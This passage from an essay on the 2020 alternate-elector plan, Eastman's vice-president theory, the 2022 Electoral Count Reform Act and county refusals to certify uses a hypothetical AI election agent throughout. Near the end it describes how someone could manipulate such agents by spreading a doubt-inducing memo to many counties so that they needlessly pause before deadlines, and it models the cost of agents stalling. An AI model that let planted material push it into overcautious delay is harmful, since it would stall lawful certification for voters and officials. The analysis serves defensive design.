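A third memo, *Statutory Requirements for December 14 Electoral Votes* (2020), dealt with logistics. Chesebro considered the lack of a governor's certificate "hardly fatal", again citing Hawaii, but he saw bigger obstacles in state law. In Nevada the secretary of state had to oversee the electors and could accept votes only for the winner of the popular vote, so he called the state "very problematic". Michigan's electors had to convene in the senate chamber. In Georgia and Pennsylvania the governor had a role in approving replacements for absent electors.

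Chesebro sent the November memo and the logistics memo to an organiser in Arizona on 10 December (*Dec. 14 vote by Arizona Trump-Pence electors*, 2020) and to one in Nevada that evening. He did not list the 6 December memo as an attachment to either message. The Nevada organiser replied to Chesebro's email (2020) that the state's own certificate "shows us with less votes than the Biden electors" and asked whether to use it for anything. The 6 December memo did not become public until 2023. Someone who had read only the November and logistics memos would have seen a plan to prepare the paperwork in case Trump won in court.

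### The meetings of 14 December

The electors met in Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and in New Mexico, which Chesebro's memos had not covered. A court reporter transcribed the Georgia meeting. *Defendant Shawn Still's Plea in Bar and Motion to Quash the Indictment* (Still, 2023), filed by one of the electors, quotes the transcript. A lawyer for Trump told the group that they were meeting because the campaign's election contest was still pending, and compared the meeting to Hawaii. David Shafer, who chaired the meeting, said that without it "our election contest would effectively be abandoned", and the lawyer agreed.

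Nevada's six alternate electors signed their certificate outside the legislature and broadcast the ceremony online. In Michigan, according to the attorney general, 16 people met covertly in the basement of the state Republican headquarters, although the statute Chesebro had cited named the senate chamber as the meeting place. Wisconsin's ten met at the state capitol. WPR, the state's public radio network, notes that state and federal courts had already affirmed Biden's win there. The state supreme court had ruled against Trump that morning.

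In five states the signers declared unconditionally that they were the rightful electors. Pennsylvania's certificate was to take effect only if a final court order or another legal proceeding recognised the signers as the state's electors, and New Mexico's signers acted "on the understanding that it might later be determined" that they were the electors. These conditions mattered when the two states' attorneys general later reviewed the certificates. *How States Are Investigating and Prosecuting the Trump Fake Electors* (Evans, George and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pennsylvania's attorney general, Josh Shapiro, considered the electors' rhetoric intentionally misleading but did not think the document met the legal standard for forgery. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, concluded that the wording indicated the signers were not the state's legitimate electors at that time. He then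 recommended changing the law so that conditional wording could not protect people in future.

Experts questioned the slates almost immediately. Two days after the meetings, the political scientist Robert Alexander told PolitiFact that Congress should not count the Republican slates' votes because no governor had approved any of the slates.

### The defenders' case

Defenders argue that the electors took the legally proper step to preserve an unresolved claim. A candidate who won a lawsuit on 20 December would gain nothing from it if no elector had voted for him on 14 December. The 1887 Act also set out how Congress should handle "more than one return or paper purporting to be a return" from the same state, so Congress must have expected rival papers. In *Consolidated Motions in Limine*, Chesebro (2023) told a Georgia court that he had read the Act this way and had never intentionally advised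 anyone to break the law.

Edward Martin, the US pardon attorney, notes in *Final Pardon Statement of U.S. Pardon Attorney Edward R. Martin Jr* that rival slates also reached Congress after the elections of 1872, 1876 and 1888. In 1876, Democrats in South Carolina and Vermont submitted slates with no official backing. Congress rejected them, but nobody prosecuted the people involved. Martin argues that the 2020 certificates could not have fooled anyone, because they had no state seal and no governor's certificate attached.

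Two of Trump's opponents, Van Jones and Lawrence Lessig, had recommended the same precaution. The day after the election, they wrote on CNN's website that both parties' electors should vote in Pennsylvania if the result was still open. Chesebro quoted them in his 6 December memo.

The defence is strongest in Georgia. Trump and Shafer had filed an election contest there on 4 December, and it was still undecided when the electors met. According to Martin, Trump's lawyers learned only on 4 January that the court had appointed a judge, and the first conference was set for two days after Congress counted the votes. If a court had eventually ruled for Trump, he would have needed electors who had voted on time.

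### Why the argument fails for the plan as a whole

Just Security's rebuttal of Chesebro's legal claims accepts that two slates can lawfully vote, but only if there is still a good-faith dispute about which slate the state has appointed when the electors vote. The electors must also be trying to resolve that dispute through the state's legal procedures, and must want Congress to count their votes only as the 1887 Act allowed. Just Security concludes that Chesebro's plan failed this test from 6 December at the latest, because it relied on the vice president to set the Act aside.

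The defenders' own reading of the Act leads to much the same result. Still's lawyers described it in three steps:

1. If a state court makes a final decision at least six days before the electors vote, Congress must follow it.
2. If there is no such decision, the House and Senate must agree on which slate to count.
3. If they disagree, Congress counts the slate that the governor certified.

The governor of every contested state had certified Biden's electors, and Democrats controlled the House. Trump's slates therefore could not realistically have been counted unless he first won in court and the governor issued a new certificate, as had happened in Hawaii.

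Jones and Lessig recommended two slates "assuming the final count of the popular votes has not yet been certified", a condition that Chesebro quoted but did not apply. All seven states had certified their counts by 14 December 2020. The older examples also prove less than Martin suggests, since Congress rejected the unofficial slates from South Carolina and Vermont. The lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that sending those slates was lawful, and no evidence that they had any legal effect.

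### Testing the warning signs against Hawaii

Several features of the 2020 certificates look suspicious in hindsight. Kennedy's electors shared some of them.

| Possible warning sign | Hawaii, 1960 | Seven states, 2020 | Does it separate the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governor's certificate | Nixon's electors had the only one until 4 January | Biden's electors had it in every state | No |
| No pending case able to change the result | A court-ordered recount had Kennedy ahead | No recount was under way, and the remaining lawsuits faced large margins | Yes, but less clearly in Georgia |
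| Unconditional wording | Unconditional | Unconditional in five states, conditional in two | No |
| Secrecy | Both slates met at the capitol, and the press reported it | Allegedly secret in Michigan, broadcast in Nevada, transcribed in Georgia | Only in some states |

The Federalist's *The Left's 2020 Fake Electors Narrative Is Fake News* (2023), a partisan defence of Trump's electors, quotes the certificate that Kennedy's electors signed. They called themselves the "duly and legally qualified and appointed" electors and stated that the executive had certified them, although at that point he had certified their opponents. An agent that treated false or unconditional wording as proof of a plot would have flagged Kennedy's electors, who turned out to have won.

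A pending case is a better test, but only if someone considers whether the case could change the result. Chesebro's 6 December plan required a lawsuit to be pending in every state, so the existence of one is weak evidence on its own. Hawaii's 1960 recount had to shift 141 votes and had already shifted more. In 2020, by contrast, Biden won New Mexico by nearly 100,000 votes, and the campaign filed its suit there on the day the electors met. He led by 10,457 votes in Arizona and by more than 30,000 in Nevada, and courts in both states had already rejected challenges to the result.

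Georgia is harder to classify. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser, comparing it with Hawaii, notes that two counts and an audit had already shown that Biden won. But an election contest can raise questions that a recount does not, such as whether some voters were eligible, and Trump alleged in his that thousands were not. Someone relying only on the public record on 14 December could reasonably have thought the claim very weak, but could not have ruled out a court hearing it.

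An election office can always identify the official slate on a given day by checking which one has the governor's certificate. In Hawaii that was Nixon's slate until 4 January and Kennedy's afterwards, and in 2020 it was always Biden's. A careful reader could therefore have recognised on 14 December that none of Trump's slates had legal force. But recognising the plan itself as unlawful required knowing how its organisers meant to use the alternate electors' certificates, and the best evidence of that was in a confidential memo.

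### What reliance on a lawyer can excuse

Many of the electors said they had followed legal advice. American courts generally accept this as evidence against criminal intent if a defendant sought the advice in good faith before acting, told the lawyer all the important facts, and followed the advice believing it was correct. The defence is weaker if the lawyer had an obvious interest in the outcome, as a campaign's lawyer does. It also matters only for crimes that require a particular state of mind, such as an intent to defraud.

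The Georgia transcript supports parts of this defence. Before the electors voted, a lawyer told them that the meeting was needed to keep the contest alive, and they may not have known much about the wider plan. Wisconsin's prosecutors go further and allege that the organisers deceived the electors. Most of the ten Wisconsin electors told investigators that they had not expected anyone to send their certificate to Congress without a court ruling in Trump's favour, according to ABC News' *Former Trump attorneys, aides plead not guilty* (2026).

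The electors' sincerity did not affect whether their certificate was valid, because people become electors when the state appoints them under its law. Kennedy's electors may have been just as sincere on 19 December, but their votes counted because of a court judgment and a new certificate from the governor. Even if the electors were entirely innocent, an election office would have had no authority to treat their certificate as official.

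### How the prosecutions ended

The state cases depended mostly on intent and procedure. In Michigan, Judge Kristen Simmons dismissed the charges against 15 electors in September 2025 because she found too little evidence of intent. "This is a fraud case, and we have to prove intent," she said, as quoted in NPR's *Michigan judge dismisses charges against 15 pro-Trump 'fake electors'* (2025). According to Michigan Public's *Michigan dismissal highlights the challenges in prosecuting cases* (2025), she thought the defendants "sincerely believed" that the election had serious irregularities. The attorney general, Dana Nessel, insisted that they knew they were lying, but two years earlier she had said at an event that they "legit believe" Trump won, and defence lawyers had cited the remark in court.

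In Georgia, prosecutors charged three electors along with Trump and 15 others. Courts removed the district attorney, Fani Willis, because of her relationship with a prosecutor she had hired. Peter Skandalakis, who took over, asked to drop the case in November 2025, and the judge agreed without ruling on whether the plan was lawful. Skandalakis argued that the federal government was better placed to prosecute and that trying a sitting president would take years. In 2024, he had declined to charge another elector, Burt Jones, finding that Jones had relied on lawyers' advice and lacked criminal intent.

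Arizona's case failed because a judge ruled in May 2025 that prosecutors had not properly instructed the grand jury on the Electoral Count Act, which was central to the defence. The state supreme court declined to review that ruling (Gomez, 2026, *Mayes to stick with fake electors case after major court setback*). The attorney general, Kris Mayes, dropped the charges in June 2026 because she could not present the case again before a deadline. She promised to seek a new indictment (Associated Press, *Arizona prosecutors dismissing fake elector case but vow to seek new indictment*).

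Judge Mary Kay Holthus dismissed the case against Nevada's alternate electors in August 2026. She found too little evidence that they had meant to deceive officials, and said the state had withheld evidence favourable to them from the grand jury. She gave weight to the fact that they had "openly announced both their actions and their asserted purpose" (quoted in Hill, 2026, *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging 2020 election certificate*). The state planned to appeal.

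That left Wisconsin, which Wisconsin Watch's *Alleged Wisconsin fake elector accomplices to be arraigned* (2026) had described in June as one of the last remaining cases. Wisconsin has not charged any of its alternate electors. The defendants, Chesebro, Troupis and campaign aide Mike Roman, pleaded not guilty to 11 felony forgery charges on 16 June 2026. They say they were keeping Trump's options open in case he won in court. When they settled a civil suit in 2023, the electors acknowledged that Biden won the state but did not have to admit wrongdoing.

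Rick Hasen, an election-law professor, considered the elector cases among the weaker prosecutions to follow the 2020 election, partly because so many defendants said they were only preparing for a possible court victory. That makes the dismissals understandable, but none of the judges held that the certificates were valid or that Congress could have counted them.

An agent that predicted court rulings from the outcomes alone could therefore mistake this run of dismissals for approval of the plan.

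### Pardons and professional discipline

In November 2025, Trump pardoned the electors and many of the people who organised or advised them. In recommending the pardons, Martin called the electors' conduct lawful and the prosecutions partisan. A president can pardon only federal crimes, but the electors faced state charges. Troupis and Roman argue that the pardon still covers one of Wisconsin's 11 counts because casting electoral votes is a federal process. Whatever the court decides, a pardon removes punishment but does not certify a slate of electors.

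The lawyers have fared worse in disciplinary proceedings. Chesebro pleaded guilty in Georgia in October 2023 to conspiring to file false documents, and a New York court disbarred him in June 2025 because of that conviction. John Eastman, another lawyer, also promoted the plan, along with the theory of the vice president's power. A California State Bar Court judge recommended his disbarment in March 2024, and a review panel upheld the recommendation in June 2025, leaving the final decision to the state's supreme court.

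Discipline of this kind comes too late to help an election office. In December 2020, Chesebro was a licensed lawyer with experience in constitutional litigation, and his November memo cited statutes, Supreme Court opinions and a respected Harvard professor. An agent that judged the memo by its author's credentials or the number of its citations would have rated it highly.

### How much weight an agent should give a memo

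Suppose an election agent in Arizona's state election office had received the alternate electors' certificate in December 2020, along with Chesebro's November memo and a request to list both slates as the state's votes. An agent following a fixed rule would have listed only the slate on the governor's certificate. The same rule would have given the right answer in Hawaii on each date, as long as a new certificate could replace the old one. A rule that discarded all uncertified papers would have been a mistake, because a later court ruling could make one of them matter.

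An agent that judged the law for itself would have had a harder time, since much of the memo was sound, but it could have done well by checking the sources. It would have learned from the Take Care post that Kennedy was ahead in a recount when his electors voted, and that Congress counted their votes only after a court judgment and a new certificate. It could then have asked whether Arizona had either. It could not have discovered the 6 December plan from the papers in front of it, and it should not have guessed at the electors' motives. An agent that followed the responsible official and the courts would also have listed Biden's electors, without having to assess the memo.

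An AI agent should therefore treat a lawyer's memo as a set of claims to check. The memo can justify keeping a document, asking the office's own lawyer a question or looking for a court order the agent may have missed. Even a well-argued memo cannot replace a court order, because its author has no power to decide the dispute and usually works for someone who wants a particular result.

In the hypothetical county, the agent would ask which court had authorised the board to leave out the precincts. If none had, the memo would not be a reason to change the certificate.

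## The vice president's role, the 2022 Act and the cost of pausing before a deadline

The alternate electors' certificates could help Trump only if somebody in Congress cited them as a reason not to count Biden's votes. John Eastman, a law professor advising Trump, argued that Vice President Mike Pence could do this on his own authority. By the day before the count, Eastman was asking Pence only to delay it. An AI election agent that was unsure about an instruction might also decide to wait, but waiting near a deadline can change who wins.

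### Eastman's argument

The Twelfth Amendment tells the president of the Senate, who is normally the vice president, to "open all the certificates and the votes shall then be counted". The clause names the person who opens the certificates, then switches to the passive voice and names nobody to count the votes. Eastman relied on this gap in two memos with the same heading. The first *January 6 scenario* is two pages long and dates from 23 December 2020. The longer *January 6 scenario* dates from 3 January 2021. He argued as follows:

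1. The vice president counts the votes and resolves disputes about them, as John Adams and Thomas Jefferson did when they were candidates themselves. Members of Congress can only watch.
2. The Electoral Count Act of 1887 is probably unconstitutional. It has the House and Senate decide disputes separately, while the amendment provides only for a joint session. If they disagree, the Act prefers the governor's certificate, which puts governors above the state legislatures that Article II of the Constitution lets decide how to appoint electors.
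3. Pence could therefore set the Act aside and decide for himself what to do about the seven states that had sent two sets of votes.
4. He should do so "without asking for permission" from Congress or the courts. If anyone sued, judges would probably dismiss the case as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to elected officials.

In the shorter memo, Pence would announce at the end of the count that the seven states had no validly appointed electors. That would remove 84 of the 538 electoral votes and leave 454, so a majority would be 228. Trump had 232 of the remaining votes and Biden had 222. If Democrats insisted that the winner needed 270, Pence would send the choice to the House, where each state's delegation has one vote and Republicans controlled 26 of the 50.

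In the longer memo, Eastman worked through the possible outcomes. Biden won 306–232 whenever Pence followed the 1887 Act, even if the two chambers disagreed or senators filibustered. By Eastman's own analysis, Trump could win only if Pence broke the Act, either by deciding the disputes himself or by adjourning the session, in which case state legislatures also had to replace Biden's electors.

He also wanted to avoid a public debate about whether the Act was valid. In an email with the subject line *Draft 2, with edits* (2020), he wrote that Senate hearings could "invite counter views" and that it would be better for Pence "to act boldly and be challenged". Griffin also had a new theory in North Carolina, but he asked courts to accept it before anyone acted on it.

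### How strong the argument was

Some historical evidence supported Eastman. The convention that wrote the Constitution recommended that the first Senate choose a president "for the sole Purpose of receiving, opening and counting the Votes", as the Heritage Foundation notes in its guide to the Constitution. In *January 6 Process for Electoral Vote Count* (2020), a memo written for Pence on 8 December, his counsel Greg Jacob cited some evidence that Adams and Jefferson had resolved doubts about electoral votes in their own favour. Jacob also noted that in 1857 the senator presiding over the count overruled an objection to Wisconsin's votes and, at least at first, said the decision was his to make. Jacob called the historical record "muddy" and said the same of the Electoral Count Act's constitutionality.

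The argument fails mainly at its first step, because the passive voice leaves open who counts the votes but does not give the job to the vice president. Vasan Kesavan's 2002 law review article *Is the Electoral Count Act Unconstitutional?* questioned the Act long before Eastman did. Yet as the Tenth Amendment Center points out, Kesavan also concluded that the clause does not by itself empower the vice president to count. The Heritage Foundation's guide concludes that a vice president today has no constitutional right to accept or reject votes. Eastman later defended himself in the Claremont Review of Books by quoting scholars who thought the text left the vice president's powers "hidden in the passive voice". Those quotations support the claim that the text is unclear, which is much weaker than the claim that one person may decide the election.

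Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, reads the change of voice as evidence against Eastman. In an essay summarised by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he argues that the vice president acts like the presiding officer of any legislature, under rules the members can set, and that Congress counts the votes.

### Pence's answer

By 23 December, Jacob's office had collected the records of every electoral count in American history and every law review article on whether the Act was constitutional, according to *Written Statement of Gregory F. Jacob* (2022), his testimony to Congress. His view was much firmer by 5 January 2021, when he wrote *Analysis of Professor Eastman's Proposals* (2021) for Pence.

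By then Eastman no longer recommended that Pence choose between the slates himself. He wanted Pence to skip the disputed states and declare at the end that their votes would not count until each state's legislature had said which slate was correct. Jenna Ellis, another lawyer for Trump, had similarly advised on 31 December that Pence should not open the votes of six disputed states, arguing that he could not know which electors those states had properly chosen.

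Jacob listed what this would violate. The 1887 Act required Pence to take the states in alphabetical order, finish each before starting the next, and call for objections. It also sent disputes to the House and Senate and allowed only short recesses. Eastman admitted that his proposal broke several of these rules. Jacob also quoted Justice Joseph Bradley, who had cast the deciding vote on the commission that settled the 1876 election and had called the presiding officer's powers "merely ministerial". On 4 January, a federal judge in Washington had rejected a similar theory about state legislatures, calling it "somewhere between a willful misreading of the Constitution and fantasy".

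Jacob conceded that Pence would have had a much better argument if any state legislature had certified a rival slate, but none had. He predicted that Pence would probably lose in court. If judges refused to hear the case, Pence would face both chambers of Congress alone, "with no neutral arbiter available to break the impasse".

That evening Eastman emailed Jacob that Pennsylvania's legislature now looked likely to recertify its electors if Pence went ahead. The delay was thus meant to help produce the rival certification that the plan lacked. The next morning Jacob asked Eastman why Pence should not at least let Congress use the Act's objection procedure first (Jacob and Eastman, 2021). In a later email, he told Eastman that the final proposal was "more modest" but "the legal theory is not" (*Pennsylvania letter*, 2021).

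The House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol later raised another objection when Representative Pete Aguilar asked Jacob whether Eastman would want Al Gore to have had this power after the 2000 election, or Kamala Harris to have it after 2024 (CNN transcript, 2022). Both were vice presidents with a personal interest in the result. An agent could apply the same test to any new legal theory by swapping the parties and asking whether its supporters would still accept it.

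Pence announced his decision on 6 January in *The Vice President's Letter to Members of Congress* (2021). He shared the concerns about "voting irregularities" and welcomed objections from members of Congress, but he would not claim "unilateral authority" to decide which votes to count. He overstated the history slightly when he wrote that vice presidents had "uniformly followed" the Electoral Count Act. Jacob's December memo had noted an exception in 1961, when Nixon resolved the Hawaii dispute against himself. A riot at the Capitol delayed the count by several hours, and Congress then counted all 538 votes.

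A court considered the plan in *Eastman v. Thompson* (2022), a dispute over whether lawyers' privilege protected emails of Eastman's that the House committee wanted. On 28 March, Judge David Carter ordered Eastman to hand over a cache of documents and wrote that Trump and Eastman had "launched a campaign to overturn a democratic election", as Axios (2022) reported. Eastman said he had only been exploring possibilities. According to Above the Law, Carter disagreed and called the campaign "a coup in search of a legal theory". The ruling concerned privilege and did not convict anyone. It came nearly 15 months after the count, too late to help anyone decide what to do in January 2021.

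Everything Jacob relied on was available by 5 January 2021, so an AI agent with a good law library could have reached his conclusion that day. On 8 December 2020 it might well have called the question muddy, as he did. Even so, Jacob noted in his first memo that the Senate's parliamentarian would follow the Electoral Count Act unless the vice president claimed a constitutional right to do otherwise. Staff could therefore prepare for an ordinary count before resolving the constitutional debate.

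### What the 2022 Act changed

ECRA, the 2022 rewrite of the 1887 Act, rejects Eastman's theory. *Counting electoral votes in Congress* (2022), the section of the U.S. Code that governs the joint session, limits the vice president to "solely ministerial duties" and bars them from unilaterally resolving disputes over electors or their votes.

The Act also makes objections harder. Previously, one representative and one senator could force both chambers to debate a state's votes, as happened in 2005 when Senator Barbara Boxer signed an objection to Ohio's votes. An objection now needs the signatures of one-fifth of each chamber, usually 87 representatives and 20 senators. The only permitted grounds are that the state did not lawfully certify the electors or that an elector's vote was not "regularly given". Both chambers must agree before Congress rejects a vote.

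Most of the other changes, in the surrounding chapter of the U.S. Code, *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022), apply before January. Governors must issue their certificates at least six days before the electors meet, under state laws in place before election day. Congress must treat a certificate as conclusive unless a state or federal court orders a change before the day the electors meet. Candidates' federal claims go to a panel of two appeals judges and one district judge. The panel must act quickly, and the Supreme Court can review its decision in time for a final order the day before the electors meet. Nobody had used this procedure by December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

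Congress also repealed a provision that let a state legislature appoint electors later if the state had "failed to make a choice" on election day. Eastman had cited it in his longer memo as a source of the legislatures' power to replace Biden's electors.

These rules put a high value on finality, as Hawaii's 1960 election helps show. The judge there ruled for Kennedy more than a week after the electors had voted. Under ECRA, that ruling would have come too late to replace Nixon's certificate, and Congress would have been expected to count Hawaii's three votes for Nixon, even though he had lost the state. The two chambers could have rejected those votes by both sustaining an objection, but the Act gives Congress no clear way to count Kennedy's instead.

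ECRA also settled how to calculate a majority, and its rule can let a delay change the winner without anyone certifying a false result. If a state appoints no electors, or both chambers find that it did not lawfully certify them, the number of votes needed to win falls. This is close to the arithmetic in Eastman's shorter memo, although the vice president can no longer trigger it alone. Suppose a candidate wins by 276 to 262, but a state worth 15 of the winner's votes never certifies its electors. The total falls from 538 to 523, a majority becomes 262, and the other candidate wins by 262 to 261.

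### What remains open

Muller (2025), in *Administering Presidential Elections and Counting Electoral Votes After Trump v. Anderson*, regards the firm deadline as an improvement but finds that ECRA relies heavily on existing courts and procedures. The Act creates no new right to sue. Its three-judge panel is a faster route for federal claims that a candidate could already have brought. The panel is open only to a candidate who would have won the state without the alleged error, so a voter in a county that refused to certify could not use it.

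A federal court also probably could not order a governor to obey state law. Most disputes about a canvass involve state law, so state courts would have to handle them. Muller has argued elsewhere, in an article the Congressional Research Service cites, that state courts could readily enforce the governor's deadline by mandamus.

Each state still sets its own rules for recounts and election contests, and the timetables differ. Muller notes that Iowa requires a judgment in a presidential contest at least six days before the electors meet and allows no appeal. Some states have heard challenges even after the electors voted. ECRA limits the effect of a late ruling in Congress but does not require states to finish sooner.

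The meaning of "regularly given" is also uncertain. Muller thinks a vote is not regularly given if the elector takes a bribe or votes on the wrong day, or if the candidate is not eligible to be president. Congress refused three Georgia votes on similar grounds in 1873 because they were for Horace Greeley, who had died before the electors voted. But a majority in both chambers could stretch the phrase, and Muller thinks a court is unlikely to review the decision. Members have ignored legal limits before, objecting to certified results even though the old Act also described some state decisions as conclusive.

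A vice president could also repeat Eastman's move and declare the new Act unconstitutional. A writer for the Election Law Blog warned of this before Congress passed ECRA, arguing that a better statute might reduce the risk but that Eastman had planned to bypass the statute altogether. The Claremont Institute's *The Electoral Count Act Debate Understates the Vice President's Role* attributes the problem to the ambiguity of the Twelfth Amendment, which Congress cannot cure with an ordinary law. Jacob told the House committee that new statutes would make little difference unless leaders were willing to follow them. He may have been too pessimistic, because clear wording makes it easier for a lawyer in his position to say no, although the old law was clear enough for him.

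### The calendar for 2028

ECRA's date formulas produce this timetable for the next presidential election. The Georgia and Michigan dates assume that those states keep their present deadlines.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2028 | Election day |
| 13 November | Georgia's counties certify |
| 21 November | Michigan's county boards finish their canvass |
| 13 December | Governors' certificates are due |
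| 18 December | Last day for a court to order a replacement certificate |
| 19 December | Electors vote |
| 6 January 2029 | Congress counts the votes |
| 20 January | The new president takes office |

The count falls on a Saturday. Congress has moved the date by law five times since 1985, and could do so again.

The governors' deadline falls 36 days after the election, and about 24 of those are working days. By then, counties must finish the canvass and certify, the state must add up and certify the results, and any recount or lawsuit that could change the governor's certificate should ideally be over. Courts have five more days to correct a certificate. Griffin's challenge in North Carolina lasted six months. West Virginia gives counties 30 days to certify after a recount. If that rule applied to a presidential recount that ended after 13 November, the 30 days would run past the federal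 deadline.

### What a pause costs

Suppose each of about 3,100 counties used an election agent, and each agent had a 1 percent chance of wrongly stopping during the canvass. On average, about 31 counties would stall. Each state needs the returns from all of its counties. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of a state's *n* counties stalls is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 57 percent for Michigan's 83 counties and 80 percent for Georgia's 159.

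The errors would probably be correlated. If most counties used the same model, a confusing new court ruling might stop hundreds of agents at once, and in another year none might stop. Staff could plan more easily for a few scattered failures each election than for hundreds on one afternoon.

The effect of a stall depends on when it happens and whether staff can finish the work themselves. A Georgia county that stalled on 13 November would leave the state 30 days to fix the problem before the governor's deadline. If the agent stopped after a recount ended on 11 December, the state would have two days. An office that had kept its spreadsheets and trained its staff might lose an hour in either case, while one that had let its staff's skills lapse could lose the rest of the week.

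Let *p* be the chance that something is really wrong, *W* the harm that a pause would prevent in that case, and *D* the harm of pausing for no reason. Pausing is worthwhile when *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *W*). Early in the canvass, *D* is small. If *W* is 20 times *D*, the agent should pause when the chance of a serious problem is above about 5 percent. On the afternoon of the deadline, *D* might equal *W*, and the agent should then pause only if a problem is more likely than not.

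This rule is vulnerable because other people can influence the agent's estimate of *p*. Someone who wanted delay could stop the agent early in the canvass with a memo that made it 10 percent unsure, without persuading it that a legal theory was correct, and could email the same memo to a hundred counties. Chesebro's December plan similarly required only that lawsuits be pending, and Eastman's final request required only that Pence not finish the count. An agent that paused whenever it was in doubt would be easier to exploit than one that paused only for events that are hard to fake, such as a court order or a missing memory card.

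### Four defaults

A county therefore needs to decide in advance what its agent does when it cannot resolve a problem. One option is to certify and flag. The agent prepares the certificate on time, using the full canvassed totals, and attaches a description of the problem for the board, the candidates and the state. States already correct certificates when they have to. Georgia's governor, for example, issued one on 20 November 2020 and an amended version on 7 December. In 2028, a court could correct an error in a presidential total until 18 December. For other offices, the limit would be the state's deadline for a recount or contest. The weakness of this option is that a wrong result becomes final if nobody reads the flag and acts on it.

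A pause for a fixed number of hours gives people time to respond without letting the delay grow. Congress limits its pauses this way. When members object to a state's votes, each chamber has at most two hours of debate, so objections to seven states would add no more than 14 hours, plus the time to vote. A recess can last only until 10 a.m. the next day, Sundays excepted, and after five days no further recess is allowed. A county could give its agent one 12-hour pause per canvass and none on the final day. An unnecessary pause would then delay the canvass by half a day, which the county could usually make up. Without a limit on the total, an opponent could raise a new objection each time a pause ended. The agent would still need instructions for what to do after the 12 hours.

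When the agent lacks information that a person could find quickly, it makes sense to hand over to a named person. But if all 31 stalled counties called the same state lawyer, and each call took half an hour, the last county would wait more than 15 hours. Each county should choose several people before the election, because the choice of substitute can matter as much as the choice of official. Eastman's shorter memo allowed for Senator Charles Grassley to carry out the plan if Pence stepped aside. If a handover is needless, the person can simply finish the job, but if the person is part of the scheme, only a court or a higher official can correct the result.

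The last option is to ask a court. An agent cannot sue, so the county, the state or a candidate would have to, normally in state court. A judge's answer would carry more authority than one from the agent or the county's lawyer, and a higher court could correct it if it was wrong. But a case takes days even when judges hurry, and a court may decline to decide. If the agent waited for a ruling, anyone able to file a lawsuit could stop the count.

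These defaults work better together than alone. The agent would pause only the disputed change to the totals, which leaves the canvass as it was. It would continue preparing the full certificate while the named people looked at the problem and, if necessary, went to court, because delaying the certificate may be enough for a scheme to succeed.

In the hypothetical county, the agent would keep every precinct in the total and hold off on the board's instruction to drop some of them. It would notify the county's lawyer and the state's chief election official three days before the deadline. If neither replied within 12 hours and no court had intervened, it would prepare the certificate showing 30,450 votes to 29,550, with the board's instruction and the memo attached. A judge who later agreed with the board could order a new certificate.

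The same default would work less well if the board had asked the agent to remove the duplicate upload of a memory card that staff had uploaded twice. The agent could usually confirm the duplicate from the upload records within minutes and make the correction. But if the records were missing and nobody answered the phone, the agent would prepare a certificate that might count some votes twice. In a presidential election, a court could still order a correction until 18 December.

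## Whether county boards may refuse to certify

The board's majority in the invented county wants to certify a false total, but since 2020 real boards have more often refused to certify a correct one. A board could do this by telling its election agent to stop work on the certificate, so the agent would need to know when, if ever, a board has the power to stop certification.

### How boards lost their discretion

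Early American canvassers often did have discretion, and some used it to choose the winner. Miller and Wilder (2024), in *Certification and Non-Discretion*, trace how legislatures and courts took it away. (Miller is a lawyer at the Brennan Center, and the article is partly a guide to defeating refusals.)

In New York's 1792 election for governor, a committee of legislators counted the votes and could settle any dispute by majority vote. The sheriff of Otsego County had delivered the county's returns after his commission expired. The committee voted on party lines to reject every ballot from the county, which made George Clinton governor instead of John Jay. The committee had a real legal objection, because the sheriff had also become a town supervisor and state law barred holding both jobs, but its decision disenfranchised voters who had done nothing wrong. In 1799 the legislature required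 local inspectors to count the ballots in public and limited the committee to adding up their figures.

Similarly, Florida's state canvassing board rejected so many ballots in 1876 that both the presidential and the governor's race moved from the Democrats to the Republicans. The state supreme court ordered a recount that gave the governorship back to the Democrats, but Rutherford Hayes kept Florida's electoral votes and became president. Florida then passed a law that made the state board's role ministerial and barred county boards from revisiting precinct officials' decisions about ballots.

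State courts reached the same rule case by case. Georgia's 1899 ruling against canvassers who judged the validity of returns involved facts much like those of the invented county. Democratic officials in Coffee County refused to certify because of a dispute over one precinct, McDonald. Without McDonald's returns, the Democratic candidates for sheriff and state representative won by a few votes. The Georgia Supreme Court ordered the officials to meet again and certify the returns with McDonald included.

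Judges applied the rule even to returns that looked absurd. In one Colorado case, officials had tallied 1,163 ballots although only 365 people had voted. The state's supreme court held in 1911 that the board should have certified the returns and left the claims of fraud to the courts.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court explained the main reason for the ministerial rule in 1909. Most canvassers had no legal training, and letting them look beyond the returns would create "temptation and great opportunity for the commission of fraud". Two years earlier, Colorado's court had reasoned that if a board could refuse to certify, the candidate with the most votes would have to pay for a lawsuit and wait for the office. Under the ministerial rule, the losing candidate has to sue and bring evidence.

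Boards could still make a few small decisions. In 1858 Iowa's supreme court refused to overrule canvassers who had read a badly written return as "forty-three" votes when it might have said "fifty-three". In 1897 the Supreme Court of Delaware accepted that a board must check that precinct certificates are genuine and in the proper form, but held that the board could not inquire into the validity of the election. Legislatures can also give boards more power, as Georgia's did for paper-ballot precincts with too many ballots.

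A county board may not refuse to certify because it considers the certification statute unconstitutional. In *Matter of Woods* (1893), the New York Supreme Court held that a ministerial officer cannot refuse a statutory duty on that ground. A board therefore may not disregard the statute in the way Eastman urged Pence to disregard the Electoral Count Act. This rule lets an election agent reject many novel legal theories without deciding whether they are right.

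### Refusals from 2020 to 2024

To obtain a writ of mandamus, a plaintiff usually has to show that the duty is ministerial and that no other adequate remedy exists. Both are easy to show when a board has simply refused to certify. Miller and Wilder describe the first four refusals below.

| County | Reason given | What ended the refusal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne, Michigan, November 2020 | A discrepancy in the number of mail ballots | A colleague proposed asking the state for an audit | Under two hours |
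| Otero, New Mexico, June 2022 | Distrust of Dominion's voting machines | The state supreme court granted mandamus | Four days |
| Cochise, Arizona, November 2022 | Doubts about whether anyone had properly certified the machines | A trial court ordered the board to certify | Three days from the missed deadline |
| Luzerne, Pennsylvania, November 2022 | Paper shortages at polling places | Officials contacted 125 precinct judges, and a candidate sued | Two days |
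| Washoe, Nevada, July 2024 | Mistakes by the county's election office | The county's lawyers advised that the duty was mandatory, and the state went to court | Seven days |

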